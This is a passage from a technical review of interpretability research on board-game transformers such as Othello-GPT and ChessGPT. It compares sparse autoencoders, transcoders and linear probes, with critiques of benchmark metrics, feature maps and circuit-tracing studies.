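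On the raw activations, the detector separated illegal from legal replacements with an AUROC of 0.68. It did best on moves that flanked no discs (about 0.76) and worst on moves to occupied squares (about 0.60). One possible reason is that a move that flanks no discs flips none, so the model has less of its board representation to update. Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and say they have shown only a correlation between step length and legality.

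They then measured step length between lists of latent activations instead of between residual stream vectors. Several dictionaries improved on the raw activations, and the Gated one did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of eight dictionaries on the same test games. But when they scored one legal replacement against another, every dictionary gave an AUROC between 0.485 and 0.508, and chance variation that small is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.07.

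A supervised linear probe does much better than the detector. Cao and colleagues trained one on labelled legal and illegal moves, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89% on held-out games. The comparison is approximate because the test sets differed, but the probe's task was harder in one respect, since it used only the activations at the move itself. Those activations therefore contain easily readable information about legality, and step length captures a small part of it.

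The detector would be of little use as an alarm. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games, of which 885 were legal throughout. If each of the others contained a single illegal move, about one move in 500 was illegal. On raw activations, at the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms, the detector catches 66% of illegal moves but also flags 32% of legal ones. With illegal moves so rare, only about one alarm in 240 would be correct.

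Step length beat both the length of the activation vector and the angle between successive steps in eight of the nine spaces (the raw activations and the eight dictionaries). The angle never exceeded an AUROC of 0.569. Illegal moves increased vector length in some spaces and decreased it in others, so a detector based on vector length would need labelled examples to determine which direction of change indicates an illegal move.

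The gain from the Gated dictionary shows that latents trained on separate positions can preserve, and even emphasize, information about how one position follows from another. This is weaker evidence than a board score. Step length combines all 8,192 latents into one number, so the result does not identify a latent for illegal moves or show that any latent represents a rule. Only some dictionaries helped, so the benefit depends on how a dictionary was trained.

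### Rankings on language models

A ranking from board games would be most useful if it predicted which methods work best on language models. The obvious place to check this is *SAEBench*, a language-model benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics, none of which uses a board. Most of their conclusions concern Gemma-2-2B, Google's language model with about two billion parameters.

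Besides loss recovered and automated descriptions of latents, SAEBench includes these six tests:

- *Sparse probing* measures how well one latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept such as sentiment.
- *Absorption* looks for gaps in general latents. If one latent represents "pig", the latent for "mammal" may stop firing on pigs, since using one latent instead of two is sparser.
- *RAVEL* checks whether editing latents can change one attribute without another, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while it still links the city with French.
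- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender when predicting profession, and measures how far switching off a few gender latents corrects it.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's probe suffers.
- *Unlearning* measures whether suppressing certain latents removes knowledge of biology without harming other abilities.

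Four comparisons appear in both settings:

| Comparison | Board-game models | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and newer designs | Standard has lower coverage than p-annealed | Standard is worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but best on single-latent probing at high L0 |
| Gated and p-annealing | Similar coverage; Gated sometimes has higher loss recovered | Gated has higher loss recovered; p-annealing does better on absorption |
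| Matryoshka and other designs | No clear difference | Matryoshka is best on five of the eight metrics |
| Larger and smaller dictionaries | Larger ones do better on both board scores | Larger ones do better on loss recovered and automated descriptions, but most designs get worse on absorption and SCR |

Newer designs also generally outperform the standard autoencoder on language models, but on Gemma, standard autoencoders with an L0 above 200 scored best on single-latent probing. This one exception is awkward because single-latent probing is the closest counterpart to coverage. Both measure how well the best single latent detects a known fact.

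Matryoshka autoencoders provide the most direct evidence that board scores can miss a design's advantages. They train nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This encourages the early latents to stay general. On Gemma, the design did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, especially at L0 values from 40 to 200. Bussmann and colleagues found no such advantage on the board scores, so board results alone would have given no reason to prefer it.

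This is surprising, because coverage should be sensitive to absorption. If a dictionary has a latent for "pawn on e4 and knight on f3", its latent for "pawn on e4" might stop firing when the knight is on f3, which would lower that latent's recall and the coverage score. A Matryoshka dictionary should avoid some of this loss. Perhaps absorption is less common in these models than in Gemma, or perhaps the Matryoshka design prevents it mainly for broad categories, such as "mammal", that a list of single squares does not contain.

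Model size may matter as well. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, and found no Matryoshka advantage on SCR. They suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions less clearly. Othello-GPT is smaller still, with 25 million parameters. Board rankings may therefore fail to predict results on Gemma as much because of model size as because games differ from text.

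### Disagreement among the language benchmarks

The language metrics may be unreliable. Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested five of the SAEBench metrics and a newer version of sparse probing. SCR and TPP failed badly. In versions that switch off 500 latents, both scores fell as training progressed, which would mean that training makes a dictionary worse. Chanin also built synthetic activations from 16,384 known features and scored a perfect dictionary of those features. SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. He advises against using either metric, but they account for two of Matryoshka's five wins on Gemma.

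The metrics also agree less when the dictionaries are more alike. Chanin measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.44 across four very different dictionaries and 0.08 across four similar ones. The metrics therefore don't provide a single language-model ranking that board scores could predict. At best, board scores could predict large differences that appear on several metrics.

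Random variation in training adds to the problem. When Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each, the best variant on several metrics was different for every seed. Rankings by board score could also depend on the seed if they use only one dictionary per setting, particularly for designs as close as Gated and p-annealed autoencoders.

His synthetic data did support sparse probing, whose scores rose with the similarity between a dictionary's directions and the true ones. But with 16 latents, almost every dictionary detected single features with over 99% accuracy, so the test barely distinguished dictionaries whose match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Researchers could use chess dictionaries for a similar check on a trained network by running the language metrics on chess concepts and seeing which metrics agree with coverage and board reconstruction.

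### A test of usefulness

A dictionary that ranks well may still be no better than simpler tools. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this classifier with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the model's activations.

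To simulate how a practitioner would choose a method, the researchers picked the one with the best validation score for each task and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the dictionary method had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it to the available options slightly lowered average test performance. Adding it gave no overall gain when training examples were few or one class was rare. Dictionary probes did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations when training data was mislabelled or when test data came from a different distribution.

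A latent can seem to match a concept more closely than it does. For example, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it had learned the English phrase rather than the idea. One of the dictionaries' successes was on a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, where a single latent classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than logistic regression did, although the regression could also help to find the errors.

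Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight dictionary designs on Gemma-2-2B, including Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealed and Matryoshka autoencoders. Newer designs gave slightly better probes on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. Designs that scored very differently on some SAEBench metrics therefore performed similarly on this practical task.

The shortfall against supervised methods appears in the board-game models too. It is unclear whether better dictionaries would close the gap on language tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a network's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, and suggest studying the question in board-game models. One experiment would train classifiers on a few labelled chess positions to recognise a concept such as a pin, using the raw activations, the dictionary's latents or the true piece placements as input.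 If the true placements helped much more than the latents, the dictionary would be the problem. If they helped no more than the raw activations, even a perfect dictionary of piece placements would help little with that task.

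## Dictionary features and probes compared layer by layer in Othello-GPT

The design comparisons on Othello-GPT and ChessGPT used dictionaries trained only on activations after the sixth layer. Du, Hong and colleagues trained autoencoders and linear probes on all eight layers of an Othello model in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025). They concluded that early layers capture fixed attributes, such as the edges of the board, and that deeper layers track changes in tiles. They also claimed that autoencoders give more "disentangled" insights than probes, which they said mainly detect features that help classification.

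### The model, the dictionaries and the probes

Du and colleagues trained their own model, with the same depth and width as Li and colleagues' original, on the same random games. They don't report how often it predicts illegal moves, so it could be as accurate as the original or as weak as Huben's.

The autoencoders are standard and read the residual stream after each layer's MLP. The latent indices go up to 1,016, which suggests dictionaries of 1,024 latents, the size Huben used. The paper gives no L0 or reconstruction error for any layer. A feature could therefore seem to be missing from a layer because the model lacks it there or because that layer's dictionary is poor.

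The probes have separate weights for "empty", "own" and "enemy", with one output per square. As printed, the formula applies a softmax across the 64 squares, which would make the probabilities for "own" sum to 1 over the whole board, even though the mover usually owns many squares. This may be a notation error. Probe accuracy rose with depth in both runs that Du and colleagues plotted.

A model can produce part of such a rise without tracking flips. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that a classifier given only a record of who placed each disc, without simulating any flips, could predict the board with 81% accuracy on mover-relative labels. An early layer whose probe scores 80% may therefore encode little more than which player made each past move. Garg calculates that the best linear probes, at 99%, recover 92% of the gap between this 81% floor and a perfect score. The linear probe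 for black-or-white labels scores 74%, below the corresponding floor of 80%.

### Two maps of tile colour

To see which squares the dictionaries represent, Du and colleagues trained autoencoders from ten random seeds. For each seed, they took the 50 best latents with an AUROC above 0.7 for some square being empty, own or enemy. They counted how often each square appeared and mapped the totals for each layer. The corners and edges stood out in layer 1, while the central squares and edges were prominent in layers 2 and 4. Du and colleagues suggested that the latents in these deeper layers could be tracking central discs, which flip often.

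A probe has a direction for every square, so a map of those directions would be uniform. Du and colleagues instead compared each probe direction with the weights of the neurons in the layer's MLP and counted the neurons whose weights pointed in a similar direction. The resulting maps were more dispersed than the dictionary maps and lacked their clear patterns.

| | Dictionary map | Probe map |
|---|---|---|
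| Units counted | Latents on the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Board facts | Empty, own or enemy | Own only |
| Test | AUROC on game positions | Cosine similarity between weights and probe direction |
| Cut-off | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Units kept | At most 50 per seed | All above the cut-off |

The two maps differ in every row, so comparing them is weak evidence about dictionaries and probes as methods. The probe map mostly shows how closely individual neurons align with the probes, and a network can represent the board clearly in its residual stream without devoting single neurons to single squares.

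The cut-offs aren't equivalent either. A cosine of 0.2 is well above the 0.035 typical of random directions, but it implies only weak classification. Suppose that activations are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, and that the probe's score is positive exactly when the square is the mover's, in half of all positions. A neuron whose weights have a cosine of ρ with the probe direction then has

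$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For ρ = 0.2 this is 0.59. A neuron would need a cosine of about 0.44 to reach the 0.7 required of the latents. Real activations are less evenly spread, so these figures are only rough.

Even an AUROC cut-off of 0.7 is low for tile colour, because a latent can pass it without carrying any information about colour. If a square is empty in 47% of positions and the players share the rest equally, a latent that fires whenever the square is occupied fires in every "own" case and in 36% of the others. Its AUROC is 0.82 for both "own" and "enemy". The 50 best latents may score well above the cut-off, but the maps combine all three states, so they don't show how many latents distinguish the players' discs.

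Corners and edges may also stand out in layer 1 because the owners of their discs are easier to predict from the move list. A corner disc never flips, and other edge discs can flip only along their edge, because every other line through them runs off the board on one side. An interior disc can flip along four lines. A layer that has barely begun to track flips should therefore classify corner and edge squares best. The maps would then reflect how difficult each square is to classify, which is a simpler explanation than a separate representation of edges or the board's shape.

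Using ten seeds makes it less likely that the pattern arose by chance in one dictionary. But a total over seeds doesn't show whether a square appeared in every dictionary or many times in a few. Varying the seed also tests only the dictionaries' stability, since all ten could reproduce a quirk of the model they were trained on.

### Tile stability

A disc is stable if no later move can flip it. Stability matters to good players, and Du and colleagues describe it as a feature that nobody had examined in these models. They labelled 104,000 positions, 52 from each of 2,000 games, with three rules. An occupied square counts as stable if it is

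- a corner,
- an edge square directly next to a stable square, or
- an interior square whose eight neighbours are all stable.

They treated a latent as active when its activation exceeded zero, and looked for latents that predicted whether a particular square was stable with an AUROC above 0.8.

These rules, as written, do not match the definition. The edge rule ignores colour, so if White holds the corner a1, Black holds b1 and c1 is empty, it marks b1 as stable even though White can flip it by playing c1. The interior rule can never apply if the labels spread inwards from the corners, because every interior square has at least three interior neighbours, and the first one to qualify would need other interior squares to have qualified already. In that case, only the 28 border squares can be marked stable, and every square in the paper's lists of top scores is on the border.

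Adding up the paper's lists of latents gives the following numbers of latent–square pairs above 0.8:

| | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 8 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Second run | 19 | 33 | 32 | 44 | 26 | 14 | 14 | 16 |

The counts are approximate because a few rows in the lists don't match their printed totals. Both runs peak in layers 2 to 4, as Du and colleagues report, and Huben's best counts for single squares also came from layers 2 and 3. The evidence is weaker for Du and colleagues' suggestion that layers 5 to 8 do not appear to learn stability, since layer 8 in the second run still has more than a third as many pairs as layer 4. The cut-off also exaggerates the decline. Latent 349 passes the cut-off for 26 squares in layer 4 and 13 in layer 5, but its highest score is 0.85 in both layers, and its score rises for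 some squares.

The individual scores suggest that these latents represent simpler facts than stability. In layer 2, latent 917 scores 0.95 for one corner, then 0.91, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.86 for successive squares along the edge from it. Under Othello's rules, a corner is stable exactly when it is occupied, and stability spreads outwards from it. A latent that represents only whether the corner is occupied would therefore produce this pattern.

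Latents such as 349 pass for nearly every border square, so they can't be tracking each square separately. They may instead detect that the game is well advanced. Suppose a square becomes stable at a random point in the second half of the recorded positions. A latent that fires throughout the second half would fire in every stable case and a third of the others, giving an AUROC of 0.83. The same latent would pass for every such square. In chess, dictionaries similarly gained credit for unmoved pieces by reflecting the move number. Comparing positions at the same move number would test this explanation. Cao and colleagues call the move number the strongest nuisance variable in their Othello data, so they took equal numbers of games at each move number.

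Du and colleagues acknowledge some of these doubts. They note that the latents vary between runs and that what they call stability may be a combination of simpler features, such as occupied corners and edges. They propose perturbing corner latents to test this.

Some latent numbers repeat across layers, and the paper does not explain why. Latent 349 appears in layers 4, 5 and 6, and latent 108 in layers 2 and 3. Dictionaries trained separately from different random weights would number their latents arbitrarily. The repeats could arise if every layer's dictionary started from the same weights, since neighbouring layers have similar residual streams. They could also arise if one dictionary was used for several layers, in which case a fall in the counts might only mean that the dictionary fit some layers poorly.

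### The claim about disentangling

A disentangled latent should respond to one fact and ignore others. Du and colleagues did not measure this. One could count how many distinct board facts each latent predicts, or test whether changing one latent alters how the model treats only one square. A latent that passes as a predictor of stability for 26 squares would score poorly on the first measure.

Du and colleagues also did not train probes for stability, although they present tracing stability across layers as an advantage of autoencoders. A stability probe for each layer, trained and tested on the same labels, would have allowed a direct comparison. The dictionary did let them check its latents against a new label without training anything else, but they still had to think of stability and write the rules for it, as they would have for a probe.

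Training rewards a probe only for accurate classification. This would be a serious criticism if the probes relied on incidental cues that correlate with the board. For square colour, there is evidence against this, since Nanda and colleagues could change the model's moves by editing along the probe directions.

The other comes from Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a three-way probe for each square on 50,000 games and reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 others. They then edited the activations to remove the two directions that determine such a probe's answers, and trained a new probe on what remained, which reached 33% accuracy. Always answering "empty" would normally do better, so either the classes were balanced or the new probe did not even learn how common each answer is. The large drop still suggests that the board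 colours are linearly readable from one small set of directions, because the new probe should have found redundant copies elsewhere if there were any.

### Per-layer scores on the same task

A fairer comparison tests every method on the same facts with the same metric. Karvonen and colleagues did this with activations from after layer 6, and Karvonen extended the comparison to the other layers in a blog post. He scored dictionaries and raw MLP neurons on how well they reconstructed the chess board, the Othello board and the set of legal Othello moves, using the same procedure for neurons as for dictionary latents.

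In both games, the amount of board information rose and fell across the layers in the same way for probes, dictionaries and neurons. Karvonen took this as a sign that the method was probably finding something real. Neurons did surprisingly well in Othello, although dictionaries did better, so some of the board can be read from single neurons without dictionary learning.

The one clear failure was at layer 3 of the chess model. Karvonen chose a dictionary that scored well at layer 6 and reused its design and training settings at every other layer. At layer 3, this left fewer than 100 live latents out of at least 4,096, so more than 97% were dead, and the board score was very poor. The other methods make it possible to recognize this low score as a training failure. Someone who had only the dictionary scores might have concluded that the chess model stops representing the board at layer 3.

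The shared settings also favour layer 6, because Karvonen selected them there. A peak in the dictionary curve near that layer could partly reflect this choice. The probes and neurons didn't depend on those settings but show a similar trend, so the choice is unlikely to explain all of it.

The similar trends across layers are good evidence of where board information becomes available in the model, but they only weakly suggest that the methods find the same units. All three methods read activations from the same network, so none can score well at a layer that contains little board information. As that information grows, their scores will tend to rise together, even if the probe reads single squares and the dictionary contains latents for groups of discs. The trend also depends on which score is used. Huben's count of accurate single-square latents fell after the middle layers, although probe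 accuracy stayed high.

A stricter test would compare the methods square by square. If probes can read the edges in layer 1 but the interior only in layer 4, precise latents for those squares should appear in the same order. A matching order would be more informative than two average curves with the same shape, because averages can hide differences between squares. The comparison would also show the layers where a probe can read a square but no latent reliably indicates it, which are the layers to examine for latents that represent groups of squares.

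## How Othello board features are computed from moves

Scores for each layer show where the board becomes readable, but not how the network computes it from the moves. *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, explains why a transformer cannot compute the board in a long game by replaying it, placing one disc at a time and flipping whatever it flanks. Replaying *N* moves takes *N* sequential steps, but a network with *L* layers can perform only about 2*L*, one for each attention step and one for each MLP. An Othello game can last 60 moves and the 8-layer Othello-GPT has only about 16 steps, so it must have learned a more parallel method.

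Two studies looked for parts of that method by connecting dictionary latents into circuits, in which latents in early layers help activate latents in later ones. In a third, Zhang matched individual latents to board facts and altered some of those latents to see how the predicted moves changed. This section counts layers from 1, although all three studies count from 0.

### Tracing a latent back to earlier ones

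Researchers often find circuits by activation patching, in which they change one part of the activations and see how the network's output changes. Repeating this for every latent is slow, and the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) avoids patching by using the fact that most of a transformer's operations are sums.

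Their Othello model has 6 layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and about 1.2 million parameters, and its accuracy is 99.5%. They trained a standard autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. Every module adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is approximately the sum of all the latents active so far, plus the embeddings of the move and its position. Dictionaries trained on the stream itself would give successive layers unrelated sets of latents, so nobody could subtract one set from the other to see what a layer had added.

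An attention head gives a weight to each position up to the current one and adds up what it reads there. He and colleagues treat the weights as constants, at the values they take on the chosen game. The input to latent *Y* of an attention layer at move *i* then splits into separate terms:

$$\tilde w_{Y,i}\approx b_Y+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\;\mathbf{e}_Y W_O^h W_V^h\sum_k c_{k,j}\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

Here *A* is the weight that head *h* gives to move *j*, and the two *W* matrices determine what the head reads and writes. The earlier latent *k* has direction **d** and activation *c* at move *j*, and **e** holds the encoder weights of latent *Y*. Each term is the contribution of one earlier latent at one move through one head. The network rescales the residual stream before each module reads it, and the method treats that scale as a constant too.

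An attention head computes each score by multiplying the residual streams at two positions. Both streams are sums of latents, so a score splits into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each position. The softmax function then computes the attention weights from all the scores together. The method can explain an individual score, but not why it was higher than the others.

MLPs are harder because a neuron's output is not proportional to its input. He and colleagues use an approximation for activation functions of the form *x*·σ(*x*):

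$$\mathrm{ADC}(k)=\mathbf{e}_Y W_{\text{out}}\Big(W_{\text{in}}\,c_k\mathbf{d}_k\odot\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

With a ReLU, σ is 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones. The "approximate direct contribution" holds these values fixed and divides the signal through the active neurons among the latents that supplied it.

### From three moves to one flipped disc

One of their examples traces how the model registers a flip. White plays d2 at move 6, Black plays c3 at move 7, and White plays b4 at move 8. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so White's last move flips the disc on c3.

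1. At move 8, attention heads in layer 1 read the last three moves and switch on three latents, one for each disc. The heads also supply the owner: mine, theirs, mine.
2. The MLP in layer 2 combines these latents and switches on its latent 379, which represents c3 and d4 as White's.
3. Attention in layer 3 adds board information from earlier moves and switches on latent 474, which describes six squares around d3.

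In the third step, "mine" means the player who has just moved, the reverse of the convention used so far. At move 6 White has just moved, and a latent marks d2 as "mine". White also made move 8, so one head can copy this label to move 8 unchanged. At move 7, a latent marks c2, d3 and e4 as "mine" for Black. A different head carries these labels to move 8, where they contribute to a latent that marks the same squares as "theirs". He et al. infer from the attention patterns that one head reads the mover's own moves and the other reads the opponent's.

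One attention head in layer 2 attends only to the opponent's moves. In a trace of one of its scores, the largest contributions came from the position embeddings and from latents for the colour of the current move. Position alone determines the colour only until a player has to pass, so the colour latents may matter more after that.

The example suggests that the model saves steps at move 8 by collecting partial boards it computed at earlier moves and correcting them for the newest flip, instead of replaying the game. A copied board can be out of date. Move 7's board, for instance, still has a black disc on c3. He et al. speculate that newer information usually cancels such errors and that the model makes wrong predictions when the errors remain, but they did not test this.

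### How well the attributions hold up

He and colleagues chose these circuits because they were clean. They picked the input at random and started from the most active latent in the third attention layer. The latent's top three contributors account for only a small part of its activation, but they say that most of the other contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning.

They checked the MLP approximation on a larger sample of 180 latents, the three most active in each of 6 MLPs on 10 inputs. For each latent, they compared the five largest contributors according to the approximation with the five found by direct patching, which recalculates the MLP without one earlier latent. The overlap (shared latents divided by all latents on either list) averaged 0.68, about the score for two lists that share four of their five latents (0.67). The approximation is therefore a good guide to what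 drives an MLP latent, but the test covers only one MLP at a time and does not measure effects on the model's moves.

He and colleagues also describe the MLP in the flip circuit as an AND gate, which the attribution cannot establish. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* − 2), where each input is 1 if its fact holds, fires only when all three facts hold. The method gives each input a contribution of 1, but it would do the same for a neuron that only added the three inputs. Telling them apart requires removing an input and checking whether the neuron stops firing. The paper reports no such intervention on this circuit, and none that removes latent 379 and checks the predicted moves.

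The method misses some circuits entirely. For example, a neuron inside a module might compute ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) for two binary facts *a* and *b*, and the module might output 1 minus that value. This is an OR gate, since the output is 1 if either fact holds. The neuron is then off, so the method attributes the output to a constant rather than to *a* or *b*. He et al. suspect that this happens in a fifth-MLP latent whose main contributors appear to be two decoder biases. Patching can also fail here, because removing one fact changes nothing when the other also holds.

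The dictionaries were not very sparse. About 75% of the latents were dead, leaving roughly 256 in each dictionary, and Anthropic puts the average number active at 60 to 100. A typical live latent was therefore active in a quarter to two-fifths of all positions. The Anthropic team has found that latents in such dictionaries tend to have several meanings at low activations. They suggested repeating the work with sparser dictionaries and measuring how specific each latent is. He et al. had interpreted each latent from the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most. On that basis, they report latents for the current move, the owner of a square, empty squares and legal moves, which covers every type that earlier probes had found. They do not give precision or recall for any of these latents.

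*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, recommends treating any graph of latents as a hypothesis and checking its strongest links by patching or ablation. By that standard, He and colleagues' account of how the model computes a flip is a plausible hypothesis.

### What a transcoder adds to an autoencoder

An autoencoder on an MLP's output describes what the MLP produced, but each of its latents may depend on hundreds of neurons. The approximation by He and colleagues handles this by fixing which neurons are on. That pattern changes from one position to the next, so the result for the flip on c3 doesn't show whether the same latent would also fire for a flip along a row.

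A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of describing its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same two-step architecture as an autoencoder but train it to predict the MLP's output from its input **x**:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

TC(**x**) is the transcoder's output and **z** is its list of latent activations. As in an autoencoder, each latent has an encoder direction **e** and a decoder direction **d**, but here the decoder's output goes into the residual stream in place of the MLP's. The direct contribution of latent *i* in one layer to latent *j* in a later layer, at the same position, is

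$$z_i(\mathbf{x})\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j\big)$$

The first factor depends on the input, but the second depends only on the trained weights, so a researcher can list everything that might activate a latent before looking at any game. Links through attention heads still depend on which positions the heads attend to.

In the researchers' tests, the gain in clarity did not make the latents less interpretable. In one blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a language model, a rater judged 50 random latents from each kind of dictionary and found 41 of the transcoder's interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder's. However, a transcoder can match an MLP's output by different steps, so a circuit through transcoders describes the transcoders directly and the network only by inference.

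A related method, from *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), covers both attention and MLP modules. Every link is linear when attention scores are held fixed, and the method prunes unrelated latents automatically. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies transcoders, another related method, to a chess network.

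### A circuit for "A1 is legal"

One researcher used only the fixed links to map a small model of 6×6 Othello. The model has 3 layers and about 600,000 parameters, and its top prediction is legal 99.3% of the time. The researcher trained autoencoders on the attention layers, and transcoders on both the MLPs and the rescaling steps before each module. All twelve of these dictionaries recovered at least 94% of the loss.

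For a transcoder latent, the "relevance" of an earlier latent is the dot product **d**·**e** with both directions scaled to length 1. For an attention latent, the earlier latent's direction is passed through the head's weights before the two directions are compared. Neither calculation uses activations.

The researcher started from the direction that raises the model's score for playing A1 and followed the links backwards. At each rescaling step or MLP, the graph keeps the strongest positive link and the strongest negative one. The resulting tree looks like a set of rules:

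- Early latents provide simple facts, such as A1 being empty.
- Latent 145 of the second MLP fires when A1 is empty, A2 is the opponent's and A3 is the mover's own. Latent 154 detects the same pattern along A1, B1 and C1.
- A latent in the third layer's rescaling step fires on boards where A1 is legal in general. Latents 145 and 154 are its two strongest positive inputs. The two strongest negative ones fire when A1 is occupied.

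At the lower level of the tree, several facts must all be true to form a pattern, and any one of these patterns is enough at the upper level. A corner on a 6×6 board has three lines, each of which can hold one to four opposing discs before the mover's own, so 12 patterns make A1 legal. The tree includes the shortest pattern on two of the lines, and the published example does not show how the network handles the other ten.

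Latent 683 in the last MLP seems to work against this result. It also fires when A1 is legal, except when the model is predicting the final move, but it lowers the score for A1. The researcher consistently found similar latents when tracing other squares, each pointing almost exactly opposite to its square's output direction, with a cosine below −0.95.

The researcher hypothesizes that these latents even out the predictions in the middle of the game, when many moves are legal. The number of legal moves cannot be the whole reason, because the softmax already gives equal probability to moves with equal scores, however many there are. A move that flanks along several lines may get too high a score, which the inhibitory latent then lowers to match the others. Switching off latent 683 on boards with such moves would test this.

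Only the study's reconstruction scores cover whole dictionaries. The rules come from tracing one square, supplemented by average boards for each latent and counts of which latents fire together. The counts matter because a strong link in the weights has no effect if the earlier latent never fires in the relevant positions. The researcher called the report preliminary and left patching to future work, so no intervention has confirmed this circuit.

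### Transcoders trained on the network's own task

Unlike the other two studies, Zhang's thesis includes interventions, though on single latents rather than circuits. Zhang trained a 6-layer model with a 128-dimensional residual stream on about 5.7 million random 6×6 games. After layer 5, linear probes classified 98.0% of squares correctly when the labels were relative to the mover, compared with 75.5% when the labels were colours. Zhang then trained an autoencoder on the residual stream and a transcoder for the MLP at each layer, both with 8,192 latents.

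The latents use JumpReLU, an activation function that Rajamanoharan and colleagues built into sparse autoencoders in 2024. A latent with weighted sum *z* has its own learned threshold θ:

$$h_i=z_i\cdot\mathbb{1}[z_i>\theta_i]$$

The latent is off below the threshold and keeps its full activation above it. This avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes and lets the number of active latents vary with the position. In Zhang's model, simple positions activate about 15 latents and complicated ones about 40.

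The training loss counts active latents directly. Raising a threshold slightly switches off only the latents just above it, so the gradient of that count depends on how often *z* falls close to θ:

$$\frac{\partial L_0}{\partial\theta_i}\approx-\frac{1}{n\varepsilon}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{z_i^{(j)}-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The function *K* picks out values within a narrow band around the threshold, with ε = 0.001.

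Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders to match the MLP's output, whereas Zhang trained them to minimize the whole model's error in predicting the next move, with the transcoder in place, plus the number of active latents. Zhang argues that because the model stays almost as accurate as before, any latents that remain hard to interpret must reflect the original network's representations. This does not follow, because the loss doesn't require the transcoder to reproduce the original activations, and a transcoder with 8,192 latents could learn a different way to predict legal moves. Measuring how closely its output matches the MLP's would help show whether it did. The model's accuracy with that MLP removed would also be a useful baseline, since a layer that matters little is easy to replace.

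### Decision trees for thousands of latents

To interpret the latents, Zhang borrowed a technique from *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which fitted decision trees to single neurons. A decision tree predicts whether a latent fires from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Zhang supplied about 700 possible questions, on topics including who owns each square, which discs have just flipped, the last six moves and the stage of the game. Trees could be up to 10 questions deep, and Zhang used the shallowest one with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one if none reached that score.

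The table gives the share of analysed latents whose tree passed each F1 cut-off. The 0.90 columns follow from the thesis's counts.

| Layer | Transcoder L0 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.99 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 10.3 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 16.8 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
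| 4 | 19.2 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 29.9 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 6 | 227.9 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later layers hold complex ones, and relates this to the argument in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the model relies on many local rules. The decline is clear at the stricter cut-off, but at 0.90 the transcoder figures fall and then recover, and the autoencoder figures rise before they fall. Many late latents therefore have fairly accurate trees, but these are often too deep to read as rules. In layer 5, 74% of the interpretable transcoder latents need between 5 and 10 questions.

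Zhang's examples include early latents that fire until a certain square has been played. For squares outside the centre, this means that they fire while the square is empty. A layer 2 latent detects the last stage of the game. A layer 5 latent fires when the opponent holds a particular square, and a single question predicts when it fires with an F1 of 0.959.

Latents with exact rules also become rarer in later layers among those the model needs. Zhang removed the least active transcoder latents in each layer for as long as accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. The number of remaining latents with an F1 above 0.99 was 150 out of 291 in the first layer and 2 out of 800 in the last.

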